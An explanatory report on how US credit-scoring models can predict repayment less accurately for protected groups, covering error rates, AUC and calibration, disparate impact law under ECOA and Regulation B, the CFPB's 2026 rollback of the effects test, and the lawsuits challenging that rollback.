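# Rules requiring equal model quality across groups in lending, and how lenders respond

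## How does a lender's model work, and when is it better for one group than another?

Lenders in the United States use statistical models to decide who gets a credit card, car loan or mortgage, and at what price. A model uses an applicant's financial record to estimate how likely that person is to repay. Federal law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other traits. People who share such a trait are called a protected group, and researchers and regulators compare them with a reference group, such as white or male applicants.

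Credit models often predict repayment less accurately for protected groups. A lender can therefore use one formula for everyone, approve every group at the same rate, and still turn away more good borrowers in one group than in another. An equal-quality rule would require a credit model to predict equally well for protected and reference groups. Lawyers and economists disagree about whether US law already contains such a rule, how lenders would respond to one, and whether protected groups would gain. Those disputes depend on what it means for a model to predict well.

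### From score to cut-off to price

*What is a credit score?*, a consumer guide from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, defines a credit score as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as how likely someone is to pay a loan back on time. Scoring companies compute it by formula from a person's credit report, the file of loans, balances and late payments that private credit bureaus keep. The three national bureaus introduced one such score, VantageScore, in 2006, though the FICO score is better known. John Ulzheimer, in VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* (2017), explains that scores predict how likely a person is to fall 90 or more days behind on any obligation in the 24 months after scoring. The missed payment need not be on the loan the person is applying for.

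A bureau score ranks people by how likely they are to repay, but does not give a probability of repayment. FICO explains that borrowers with scores of 760 will, as a group, repay at a higher rate than those at 700, and those at 700 at a higher rate than those at 640, but that the repayment rate at any given score changes with the economy. A lender that wants a probability has to estimate it from how recent loans have performed. Many lenders also build their own models, using information from the application such as income and length of employment.

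The simplest way to turn a score into a decision is to set a cut-off and approve applications that score above it. Each bank chooses its cut-off based on how much risk it is willing to take, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the examiners' manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor. Some banks use two scores, each with its own cut-off. They approve applicants who pass both, refuse those who fail both, and use past loss rates to decide on those who pass only one.

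Lenders also use scores to set interest rates. Suppose a lender wants an 8% return on one-year loans, and borrowers who default pay back nothing. If 5% of borrowers default, the lender must charge 1.08 ÷ 0.95 − 1, or 13.7%, because the other 95% have to repay enough to provide the return on all the loans. If 10% default, it must charge 20%.

Real borrowers default part-way through a loan, and lenders recover some of the money. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, obtained data from a large US online platform that automates both approval and pricing. The platform summarises risk as a cumulative loss rate:

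(1 / P₀) × Σₜ f(t) × (Pₜ − Rₜ)

Here P₀ is the sum lent, f(t) the probability of default in period t, Pₜ the principal still outstanding then, and Rₜ the amount the lender expects to recover. If a borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting in a period when they still owe $7,000 on a $10,000 loan, and the lender expects to recover $1,000, that period adds $300 to the expected loss, or 3% of the sum lent. The platform then sets a target return that rises with the loss rate, so a riskier borrower pays more both to cover the expected loss and to give the lender a higher return for taking the risk.

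### Four results and two error rates

Every realistic cut-off produces mistakes. *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, a set of pages on research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, sorts the results into four kinds. A lender can approve someone who repays (a true positive) or someone who defaults (a false positive). It can refuse someone who would have defaulted (a true negative) or someone who would have repaid (a false negative).

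The true positive rate is the lender's approval rate among applicants who would repay, and the false positive rate is its approval rate among applicants who would default. A lender wants a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate, but changing the cut-off raises or lowers both together. A stricter cut-off, for example, refuses more defaulters but also more repayers. To improve one rate without worsening the other, the lender needs a model that better separates applicants who would repay from those who would default. "Model quality" here means how well a model separates them.

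Some authors use "false positive" for a bad borrower whom the model classes as good, but Green, a former CFPB data scientist, uses the term in *Algorithmic Fairness in Lending* for a good borrower whom it classes as bad.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. In each group, 800 applicants would repay and 200 would default. The lender approves 760 people in each group.

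| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 720 | 640 |
| Defaulters approved | 40 | 120 |
| Repayers refused | 80 | 160 |
| Defaulters refused | 160 | 80 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 76% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 60% |
| Default rate among approved borrowers | 5.3% | 15.8% |

If the lender chose 760 applicants at random from either group, about 608 of them would repay. When it uses the model to choose 760, it gets 112 more repayers than that in group A but only 32 more in group B. Two in three of the people the lender refuses in group B would have repaid.

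The difference also affects the lender's profit. Philadelphia Fed researchers assume, for illustration, that a lender needs the revenue from four repaid loans to make up for one default. On that assumption, the lender earns the profit of 560 good loans from group A (720 minus 4 × 40) and 160 from group B (640 minus 4 × 120). It would earn nothing by approving all 1,000 applicants in either group.

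No lender can fill in two of the table's rows, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers have to estimate this, so a true positive rate in a real study rests partly on that estimate. With that caveat, the Philadelphia researchers found the same kind of gap in practice. They compared applicants from low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods, where median income is below 80% of the metropolitan area's, with everyone else. At any single cut-off, repayers from the poorer neighbourhoods were less likely than other repayers to get a loan.

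### AUC and calibration

Error rates depend on where the lender puts its cut-off, but a measure called the area under the curve (AUC) does not. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen repayer has a better score than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting as half. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. If the lender in the example scored applicants only as pass or fail, its AUC would be 0.85 for group A and 0.60 for group B.

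Measured gaps are smaller than that. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, tested a widely used credit score on Experian credit files from 2006 to 2016. Its AUC was 0.802 for people in ZIP codes with a Black and Hispanic majority and 0.864 for people elsewhere. Given one person who repaid and one who defaulted, the score ranked them in the wrong order about 20% of the time in the first group and 14% in the second. The AUC was 0.735 for people in the lowest fifth of incomes and 0.867 for everyone else. A ZIP code is a rough stand-in for a person's race, so the gap between racial groups may well differ from the gap between neighbourhoods.

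AUC figures from different settings are hard to compare. Coots and colleagues rebuilt the online platform's risk model and got an AUC of only 0.665, but they could test it only on loans the platform had made. The platform had already screened out many applicants who were easiest to recognise as bad risks, which makes the remaining borrowers harder to rank.

A model is calibrated if people in every group default about as often as it predicts, so that about 10% of those assigned a 10% risk default. A calibrated model can still be poor at distinguishing between applicants. In the example, a model that assigned every applicant a 20% risk would be perfectly calibrated for both groups but couldn't tell any applicant from another.

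In the platform audit, calibration improved with almost no change in ranking accuracy. The rebuilt model, which used neither race nor sex, understated the default risk of Black borrowers and somewhat overstated that of women. When Coots and colleagues added race and sex as inputs, predicted and actual default rates lined up for every group, but AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. The platform had withheld its risk score, so the finding about its own model is indirect, but it is supported by the fact that Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers at any given interest rate.

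A score that only ranks people is calibrated across groups if the same score goes with the same default rate in each group. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. Among those aged 35 to 42 with a VantageScore of 650, 61% of Black people fell delinquent in the next four years, compared with 47% of white and 39% of Asian people. VantageScore's 2022 study had found no such bias. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and traced it mainly to the study's use of ZIP codes in place of individual race. They also note that Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found no calibration bias among mortgage applicants, so the question is not entirely settled.

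Bakker and colleagues also compared people with the same later repayment record, and found that Black people had received lower scores than white people. This can be true even if the same score overstates Black borrowers' creditworthiness when people with equal scores are compared. A lender setting a price wants to know what share of people who score 650 will default, which is a question about calibration. The true positive rate is the chance that someone who would repay clears the cut-off, which is what an applicant of that kind wants to know.

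Default rates among approved borrowers are the easiest of these figures to obtain, but they can mislead. Coots and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender that estimates everyone's risk perfectly and approves all applicants whose risk is below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the groups' default rates will differ even though the lender has made no error. The gap between 5.3% and 15.8% in the earlier example does reflect worse prediction, but only because the two groups contain equal numbers of repayers and the lender approves equal numbers from each.

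### Three demands that sound alike

Equal treatment means using the same inputs, formula and cut-off for every applicant, whatever their group. The lender in the example may fully meet this requirement without even knowing who is in group B. Lawyers call a violation of it disparate treatment.

Equal outcomes means equal approval rates and equal prices. The usual measure for approvals is the adverse impact ratio, the protected group's approval rate divided by the reference group's. Here it is 76 ÷ 76, or 1, the best possible result.

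A model has equal quality across groups when it predicts equally well for each. The strict form of this standard, equalised odds, requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. In the example, the true positive rates differ by 10 percentage points and the false positive rates by 40. Lawyers and statisticians say such a model has differential validity.

The lender's pricing determines which borrowers pay for its poor predictions in group B. Suppose the lender makes one-year loans, recovers nothing from defaulters, wants an 8% return overall, and charges all 1,520 approved borrowers the same rate. That rate has to be 20.7%. The lender then earns 14.4% on group A and 1.6% on group B, so the borrowers who repay in group A cover the cost of the poor predictions in group B. If it could charge each group according to its own default rate, group A would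 pay 14% and group B 28.3%, and the borrowers who repay in group B would bear that cost instead. The audited platform's returns resemble a mild version of the single-price case. Its loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

Equal quality does not guarantee equal outcomes either. Suppose only 600 of 1,000 applicants in a group C would repay, and the model works as well there as in group A, approving 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. The lender then approves 540 repayers and 80 defaulters, or 62% of the group, and the adverse impact ratio against group A falls to 0.82. To match group A's 76% approval rate with the same model, the lender would have to give group C a lower cut-off, which breaks equal treatment and lets in more defaulters.

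Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, describe a case more extreme than group B's. A lender approves half the applicants in each of two groups, using highly accurate scores for one and coin flips for the other. Approval rates are equal, but creditworthy people in the second group get credit only by luck. Caro and colleagues take this as proof that equal approval rates are not enough to make lending fair, and that narrow point is hard to dispute.

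People disagree more about how much weight model quality should get. Green sets out the objection that income, wealth and credit records reflect past discrimination, so a lender that takes those records as given and only asks whether its model is accurate may entrench the effects of that discrimination. The opposing view is that credit models did not cause those inequalities and should not have to correct them. Green concedes that checking predictions against actual repayment is harder to criticise than comparing applicants with similar FICO scores, but he worries that in practice lenders cannot see whether the people they refused would have repaid.

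### Who bears the cost of worse predictions

When a score is noisier for one group, more of its members have scores that are too low or too high for their true risk. Caro and colleagues trace a separate harm to each error. In the example, the lender refuses 80 more people who would repay in group B than in group A, and lends to 80 more who will default.

People whose scores are too low lose access to credit or pay more for it. To give some idea of the scale, Albanesi and Vamossy compared the conventional score with a machine-learning model that they trained on the same kind of credit-file data. Their model would move 22% of the people whom the conventional score labelled subprime (500 to 600 on a scale up to 850) up to the next band, near prime. Only 17% of those people went on to default, against 44% of subprime borrowers overall. Subprime applicants also got credit cards less often. After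 adjusting for age and location, about 17% of them soon had a new card, compared with 30% of near-prime applicants. Those are averages for each band, and they do not prove that a given person would have got a card if relabelled.

People whose scores are too high can get a loan, perhaps at a good rate, but can be harmed if they fail to repay it. Albanesi and Vamossy found such people among prime borrowers. Their model would classify about 4% of prime borrowers as subprime, and 26% of those people defaulted, compared with 6% of all prime borrowers. Default can lead to aggressive debt collection and court action, and it lowers the borrower's score, which makes the next loan harder to get. Caro and colleagues add that in some places debt collection can end in jail.

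When a borrower defaults, the lender sees the loss in its accounts. But if it refuses someone who would have repaid, it loses only the profit on one loan and never sees that loss, while the applicant may lose the chance to buy a car or a house or to start a business.

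## What have US regulators required of lenders?

Two federal statutes forbid lenders to turn borrowers away because of race or sex. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers almost all consumer and business credit. Regulators had to decide how these bans apply to a lender that uses the same formula for everyone. For nearly fifty years they held that such a lender could still break the law if its formula shut out a protected group without good reason. In 2026 the agency in charge of ECOA abandoned that view, and opponents challenged the change in court.

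### The statutes and Regulation B

The Fair Housing Act originally banned discrimination by race, colour, religion and national origin in selling, renting and financing homes. Congress later added sex, disability and having children. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) banned only discrimination by sex or marital status when it passed in 1974. Two years later Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age, and protected people who live on public assistance or who have used their rights under consumer credit law. Under the examination procedures the FDIC shares with other bank supervisors, a lender may not refuse credit, apply different standards, or vary the amount, interest rate or length of a loan on any of these grounds.

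Congress left the detailed rules for ECOA to the Federal Reserve Board, which issued them as Regulation B. In 1977 the Board wrote into the regulation that Congress had intended an "effects test" to apply to how lenders judge creditworthiness. It took the idea from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about employment. The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they had much to do with job performance. The Court held them unlawful without proof that the company meant to discriminate.

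The Board applied this test to lending because of a 1976 Senate committee report. The committee wrote that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, and it named *Griggs* as a guide. ECOA itself does not mention effects, and this omission later became the main ground for undoing the test.

In 1994 the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve and the other federal agencies that police lending agreed in a joint policy statement that people could bring disparate impact claims under ECOA. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, took over Regulation B in 2011 and republished it almost unchanged. It also endorsed the 1994 statement and its three kinds of proof of discrimination: overt evidence, evidence of disparate treatment and evidence of disparate impact.

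### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

A lender commits disparate treatment when it treats an applicant differently because of a protected trait. Some lenders have done this openly. The agencies' example in 1994 was a credit card with a limit of $750 for applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 for older ones. More often, regulators have to compare similar applicants to detect it. In another of the agencies' examples, a lender finds a court judgment on a white couple's credit report, talks to the couple, learns that the judgment no longer stands, and makes the loan. It then finds adverse information on a minority couple's report and refuses them without asking. The agencies did not have to prove prejudice, only a difference in treatment that the lender could not credibly explain.

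A lender that uses race as an input to its credit model also treats applicants differently by race, so the law rules out some fixes that would work. Coots and colleagues fixed their model's calibration by adding race and sex, but a lender couldn't lawfully make loans with such a model.

Disparate impact concerns rules that lenders apply equally to everyone. The agencies' example was a lender that refuses to make home loans below $60,000. The rule doesn't mention race, but it excludes a larger share of minority applicants because of their incomes or the price of houses where they live.

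A disparate impact claim has three steps. The borrower or regulator must first show that a particular policy disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender can then defend the policy by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. The challenger can still win by showing that a different policy, called a less discriminatory alternative, would serve the same need about as well with a smaller disparity. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, a law firm's summary, quotes the official commentary that laid out this test. The commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft facility, which might exclude more women than men, but which a lender could probably keep if income was demonstrably related to repaying that amount of credit.

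A case about a credit model usually depends on whether another model would have predicted default about as well and refused fewer people in the protected group. The first two steps, showing a disparity and showing a business need, usually don't settle it, because almost any model that predicts default serves a business need and most refuse a larger share of at least one protected group. Somebody has to build the other model to make the comparison, and a refused applicant has neither the lender's data nor the money to do it.

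### Measuring the gap

To assess approvals, regulators and the consultants who test models for lenders have mostly used the adverse impact ratio, which was 0.82 for group C in the earlier example. Many practitioners start to worry when the ratio falls below 0.8. That threshold comes from federal guidelines on hiring, and no federal lending regulation has adopted it.

For prices they use a standardised difference:

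(average price for the protected group − average price for the reference group) ÷ standard deviation of prices among all borrowers

The standard deviation measures how widely prices vary among borrowers. If one group pays 18% on average, the other pays 17%, and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the standardised difference is 1 divided by 5, or 0.2. The same one-point gap would give a much larger figure if nearly everyone's rate were within about a point of the average. Dividing by the standard deviation lets an examiner compare price gaps on credit cards with those on mortgages, which have a very different price range.

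Examiners also try to allow for legitimate differences between applicants, for example by comparing those with similar scores, incomes and debts. They have to judge how much to adjust for, because adjusting for everything in the lender's formula would hide any disparity that the formula itself produces.

Neither measure shows how well a model predicts. If the lender in the earlier example charged everyone the same rate, group B would have an adverse impact ratio of 1 and a standardised price difference of 0. An examiner would find nothing to investigate in those figures, even though the model predicted much less accurately for group B.

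### Ally and the car loan cases

The best-known use of disparate impact in lending concerned dealer markups on car loans and had little to do with credit models. Most Americans who finance a car do so through the dealer, who passes the application to a lender such as Ally. Ally calculated an interest rate from the borrower's credit risk, let the dealer add a markup, and gave the dealer a share of the extra interest. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department alleged that markups were 29 basis points (0.29 percentage points) higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers, 20 higher for Hispanic borrowers, and 22 higher for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers. On a $20,000 loan repaid over five years at about 6%, an extra 29 basis points costs the borrower roughly $160.

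Dealers added the markup to a rate that already reflected risk, so differences in creditworthiness could not easily explain the gap. The regulators alleged that Ally's policy of letting dealers choose the markup resulted in minority customers paying more, and that Ally had done too little to monitor it. They did not claim that Ally had told dealers to charge these customers more. Ally agreed to pay $80 million to borrowers and an $18 million penalty, without admitting the allegations. American Honda Finance, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota Motor Credit accepted similar orders in 2015 and 2016, and agreed to cap dealer markups. Economists have since studied how the orders affected borrowers.

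The data in these cases was weak because Regulation B forbids most non-mortgage lenders from asking about an applicant's race, so nobody had a record of which borrowers were Black or Hispanic. The regulators estimated this from each borrower's surname and home address, using census figures on how common each surname is in each group and who lives in each area. Industry critics said that this method misclassified many people and overstated the gaps. They also argued that a gap across all of a lender's loans could arise if minority customers went to dealers who charged everyone more. In 2018 Congress cancelled the CFPB's 2013 guidance on car lending, but the orders in these cases stood.

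### Asking lenders to search for alternatives

The Ally order concerned human discretion. By 2023 the CFPB was more worried about models, particularly machine-learning ones that use hundreds of variables. Developers can often build many versions of such a model that predict almost equally well but lead the lender to refuse different applicants. A less discriminatory alternative is therefore more likely to exist than with a simple scorecard, and the lender is best placed to find it.

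In 2023 and 2024, CFPB officials said lenders should regularly test their own models for disparities, look for alternatives with smaller disparities, and adopt them. In January 2025, the CFPB reported that its examiners had used freely available software to generate alternative versions of some credit card lenders' scoring models, and that some of these appeared to have smaller disparities at similar accuracy.

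Under the three-step test, the challenger has to produce a less discriminatory alternative, and only after somebody has brought a claim. The CFPB wanted lenders to search for alternatives before anyone complained. It never put this duty into Regulation B, and it never said how much accuracy a lender must give up for a given reduction in disparity, so lenders could reasonably complain that they did not know when they had searched enough. The search was also aimed at approval rates and prices, so a lender could satisfy the CFPB with a model that was still much worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones in one group than in another.

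### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order making it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the CFPB's rule as one of several moves to curb fair lending supervision, including the removal of references to disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) traces the rule to the executive order and notes that the CFPB had already put some of the changes into practice.

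The CFPB proposed the new rule in November 2025 and received about 64,500 public comments, most of them opposed. It published the final version, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on 22 April 2026 without changing the substance, and the rule took effect on 21 July. The rule deletes the effects test from Regulation B and adds a statement that ECOA does not recognise the test. It also deletes a comment warning lenders that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be challenged under the test.

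Disparate treatment remains illegal, as does deliberately using a neutral factor as a stand-in for race, such as choosing postcodes to avoid Black applicants. A lender that uses the same postcodes because they predict default, without intending to exclude anyone, does not violate ECOA as the CFPB now reads it.

The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. A lender now violates the ban only if it uses words or images that it knows, or should know, would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment because of a protected trait. Choices about where to open branches or advertise no longer count as discouragement.

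### Can ECOA's wording support the effects test?

The legal argument is mostly about the phrase "on the basis of" in ECOA, which forbids lenders to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and the other listed traits. The Fair Housing Act also makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of such a trait, and the federal law on age discrimination at work covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 case about the Fair Housing Act, the Supreme Court said that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just the actors' mindset, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The CFPB concludes that ECOA has no wording about consequences in the ban itself or in any closely connected provision, and that the Federal Reserve Board was wrong in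 1977 to rely on committee reports alone.

Opponents reply that "on the basis of" refers to consequences. National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) made this argument to the CFPB before the rule was final. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) adds that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs* to describe barriers with discriminatory effects. This is probably the weaker half of the opponents' case. The phrase in *Griggs* comes from the Court's opinion, and the employment statute the Court was applying does contain "otherwise adversely affect". In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court also read a very similar phrase in the law on federally funded programmes, "on the ground of", as covering only intentional discrimination.

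Opponents have a stronger argument from history. The Senate committee that handled the 1976 bill explicitly said that *Griggs* should guide the courts. Regulation B included the same guidance from 1977, and Congress amended ECOA several times without changing this. In 1995 and 1997 members introduced bills to limit ECOA to intentional discrimination, and neither passed. Opponents point out that the Court gave weight to similar behaviour by Congress in *Inclusive Communities*. Failed bills are poor evidence of what a statute means, because bills fail for many reasons, but it is hard to argue that Congress did not know how regulators were reading ECOA.

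The weight of this legislative history depends on whether a court finds the text ambiguous. The CFPB accepts that the committee reports would matter more if the text were ambiguous, but it considers the text clear and concludes that the reports cannot change its meaning.

The two sides also disagree about how disparate impact affects lenders. The CFPB worries that lenders trying to avoid liability will consider race when designing their policies, which ECOA forbids, and will avoid useful innovations because they cannot predict the effect on each group. The National Fair Housing Alliance replies that the CFPB gives no example of either problem in fifty years. It points to ordinary changes that lenders made because of the doctrine, such as changes in how they count untaxed income and treat applicants with criminal records. It also quotes a trade group whose members include the lenders Upstart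 and Chime, which called disparate impact a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination".

The Alliance also argues that the supply of credit is not fixed, so removing an unnecessary barrier helps applicants of every group and hurts nobody. That seems right for something like a pointless minimum loan size, but less obviously right for credit models. When a lender switches models, it usually approves some people it used to refuse, but it also turns down others who would have been approved before.

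The CFPB suggested that even if its reading of the text was open to doubt, it could delete the effects test and leave the question to the courts, since no court had specifically ruled on it under ECOA. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies, so the new rule doesn't bind them either. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. In the meantime, ECOA protects lenders that follow the rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

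### Special purpose credit programmes

Since at least 1976, ECOA has had an exception to its ban on considering protected traits. A lender may run a special purpose credit programme for a group with a particular need for credit. Under the old Regulation B, a for-profit lender had to write a plan that identified the group, and show that its members would probably be denied credit under the lender's ordinary standards or get it on worse terms. The lender could then ask applicants about the shared trait, including race, and take it into account.

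These programmes could help where a model predicted badly. A lender that suspected its model underrated creditworthy Black borrowers could not add race to the model, but it could offer those borrowers a separate programme with its own criteria.

For-profit lenders can no longer run credit programmes for groups defined by race, colour, national origin or sex. They may still run programmes based on other traits, such as age or religion, but under much tighter conditions. The National Fair Housing Alliance reads the rules as requiring a lender to declare that it would otherwise refuse credit to everyone in the group, a declaration the Alliance says no lender could realistically make. The new limits do not apply to programmes run by nonprofits. In June 2026, the CFPB also withdrew its six-year-old guidance on how to set up such programmes, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance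 for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

The CFPB argues that Congress meant the exception for people who would "effectively be denied credit" without it, and that no credit market today shuts people out in that way because of race or sex. The Alliance answers that no market did so in 1976 either. Congress heard then about instances of discrimination, and the CFPB does not dispute that those continue. The Alliance also points out that the CFPB relies on committee reports here after dismissing them in its argument about disparate impact. The CFPB can reply that ECOA expressly lets it set the standards for these programmes, which gives it more discretion here than on disparate impact.

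### The lawsuits

The Alliance filed its complaint in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026, together with Rise Economy, a California nonprofit, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, that sell lenders statistical tests and software for finding and reducing disparities in their models. The companies told the court that they had already lost work because lenders were reorganising in response to the rule. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but their account is also an early sign of what some lenders do when legal pressure goes away.

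Apart from their statutory arguments, the plaintiffs say that the CFPB analysed costs and benefits carelessly, skipped a required review of the effect on small businesses, and allowed only 32 days for comments, a period that included Thanksgiving. They also say that Russell Vought has no lawful authority to run the agency. The CFPB argues that the number and depth of the comments prove that people had enough time.

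If the case reaches the federal appeals court in Washington, the plaintiffs will have to contend with *Garcia v. Johanns* (2006). In a footnote to that decision, the court observed that ECOA lacks the wording about adverse effects that had supported disparate impact claims under the employment laws, but it did not decide whether ECOA allows such claims.

The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of community development groups in Massachusetts filed a separate suit in federal court in that state on 29 October. They too challenge the changes on disparate impact, discouragement and special purpose programmes. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Because the two suits are in different circuits, they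 could produce conflicting decisions, which would make Supreme Court review more likely. Neither court had issued a reported ruling by early December 2026.

### The Fair Housing Act and the states

The CFPB's rule covers only ECOA. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact are unchanged. A mortgage lender can therefore still face a disparate impact claim under *Inclusive Communities*, but a credit card or car lender faces none under federal law if the CFPB's reading of ECOA is right.

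The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has a regulation on how to prove disparate impact in housing, which it adopted in 2013, rewrote in 2020 and restored in 2023. In January 2026 it proposed to delete the regulation and leave the question to the courts. That would remove a detailed federal test, but people could still bring disparate impact claims because the Supreme Court has ruled that the Fair Housing Act allows them.

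Massachusetts has applied disparate impact directly to a credit model. In July 2025 its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that uses an automated underwriting model. The model's inputs included the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleged that this input put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. The allegations concerned who got approved and on what terms, and the state did not have to show that the model predicted worse for one group.

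New Jersey adopted a full regulation on disparate impact on 15 December 2025, covering home lending, jobs, housing and other fields. On 3 September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the complaint. The Association says that a challenger in New Jersey can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and does not have to show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. It also says that in housing and home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, whereas federal law requires the challenger to prove that one does.

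The burden of proof matters a great deal for credit models because a lender can show that it looked for alternatives and found none, but can hardly prove that none exists among all the models it might have built. The Association argues that the safest course is therefore to take race into account, which ECOA and the Fair Housing Act forbid. This describes the pressure on lenders fairly if New Jersey reads its regulation strictly. A state that accepted a careful, documented search as sufficient would be asking for roughly what the CFPB asked for in 2023 and 2024, and lenders could comply without using race to decide anyone's application. No judge had ruled on the Association's claims when it filed them.

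## Does any rule require the model to be equally good for every group?

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a lender's credit model to predict equally well for every group. A few provisions come close, and they differ in whether a lender has to measure model quality for each group, report the results, or make quality equal.

| Provision | Measure quality by group? | Report it? | Equalise it? |
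|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA's statement of purpose (1974) | No | No | Disputed |
| Regulation B's test for scoring systems that use age | No, only overall | No | No |
| CFPB's letter to the online lender Upstart (2020–2022) | Yes | Yes, to the CFPB | No |
| US rule on automated home valuations (from October 2025) | Not expressly | No | No |
| EU AI Act's duties on credit scoring (from December 2027) | Yes, for groups the system is meant for | Yes, to users and regulators | No |

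### Congress's statement of purpose

When Congress passed ECOA in 1974, it said lenders should make credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers", regardless of sex or marital status. Caro and colleagues read this as a call for equal model quality. They take "credit-worthy" to mean that a person would repay. Credit is then equally available if people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group, which means equal true positive rates. On this reading, the lender in the earlier example, with true positive rates of 90% and 80%, does not meet Congress's goal.

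The passage is probably too weak to support a rule by itself. It states an aim, whereas a lender violates ECOA by discriminating "on the basis of" a protected trait. The Act's phrase "without regard to sex" sounds more like a requirement of equal treatment than of equal quality, since a lender that uses one formula for everyone and never looks at sex has disregarded it. No lender knows in advance who would repay. If "credit-worthy" means that an applicant looks like a good risk on the available evidence, then someone with a thin file (too little credit history to support a precise prediction) isn't creditworthy, however reliably she would have paid. Caro and colleagues make a stronger point when they note that Congress wrote about creditworthy customers and not all customers, which fits badly with judging lenders by raw approval rates.

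Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, explain that higher courts generally expect a borrower who alleges disparate impact to compare the approval rates of qualified applicants across groups. This resembles comparing true positive rates, except that the borrower has to identify the qualified applicants from information such as their scores and incomes. Applicants whose records make them look riskier than they are don't count as qualified, so the comparison leaves out the people whom a poor model harms most.

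As of 2022, nobody had won a disparate impact challenge to a credit score. Kumar and colleagues attribute this partly to regulators' generous view of what counts as a business need, and partly to lenders' credible argument that scoring gives minority applicants more credit than other methods would.

### What Regulation B requires of a scoring system

ECOA allows lenders to use age in a credit scoring system only if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound", and it bars them from counting old age against an applicant. Under Regulation B, lenders must build such a system from data on actual applicants, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it from time to time to keep its predictive power.

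This quality test is very easy to pass. David Hsia, a lawyer writing in 1978, thought that "any system with a modicum of predictive power" would pass. The test also covers the applicant pool as a whole, so the lender in the earlier example, whose AUC was 0.85 for group A and 0.60 for group B, would easily pass. A lender that leaves age out of its model doesn't have to meet the test.

Other parts of Regulation B deal with the data that goes into a model. A lender that considers credit history must count accounts that a married applicant shares with her spouse. It must also consider evidence from an applicant that her credit history misrepresents her, for example because it reflects an ex-husband's missed payments. When lenders report a new account that both spouses use, the report must reflect both of them. *The Arity of Disparity* (Caro and Nelson, 2024) describes these rules as adding signal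 and removing noise from women's credit records. The regulation comes no closer than this to equalising quality. Lenders must correct a known defect in women's data, but nobody has to check whether the predictions for women then become as good as those for men.

To check whether its model is equally good for every group, a lender would need to know which group each applicant belongs to. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B bars lenders from asking about race, but it lets them ask in order to test their own compliance, as long as applicants know that answering is voluntary. Kumar and colleagues report that lenders rarely use this exception. One suggested reason is that they fear the data would help someone sue them.

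The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires reasonable steps to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" in credit reports, but this duty is owed to each consumer individually and doesn't involve comparing groups. That would be so even if a score could be inaccurate in the legal sense. The duty concerns the facts in a person's file, and Caro and colleagues note that courts have treated scores as opinions about the future, which can't be true or false. The decisions they cite are about ratings of bonds and mortgage securities, however, so the point is less settled for consumer scores.

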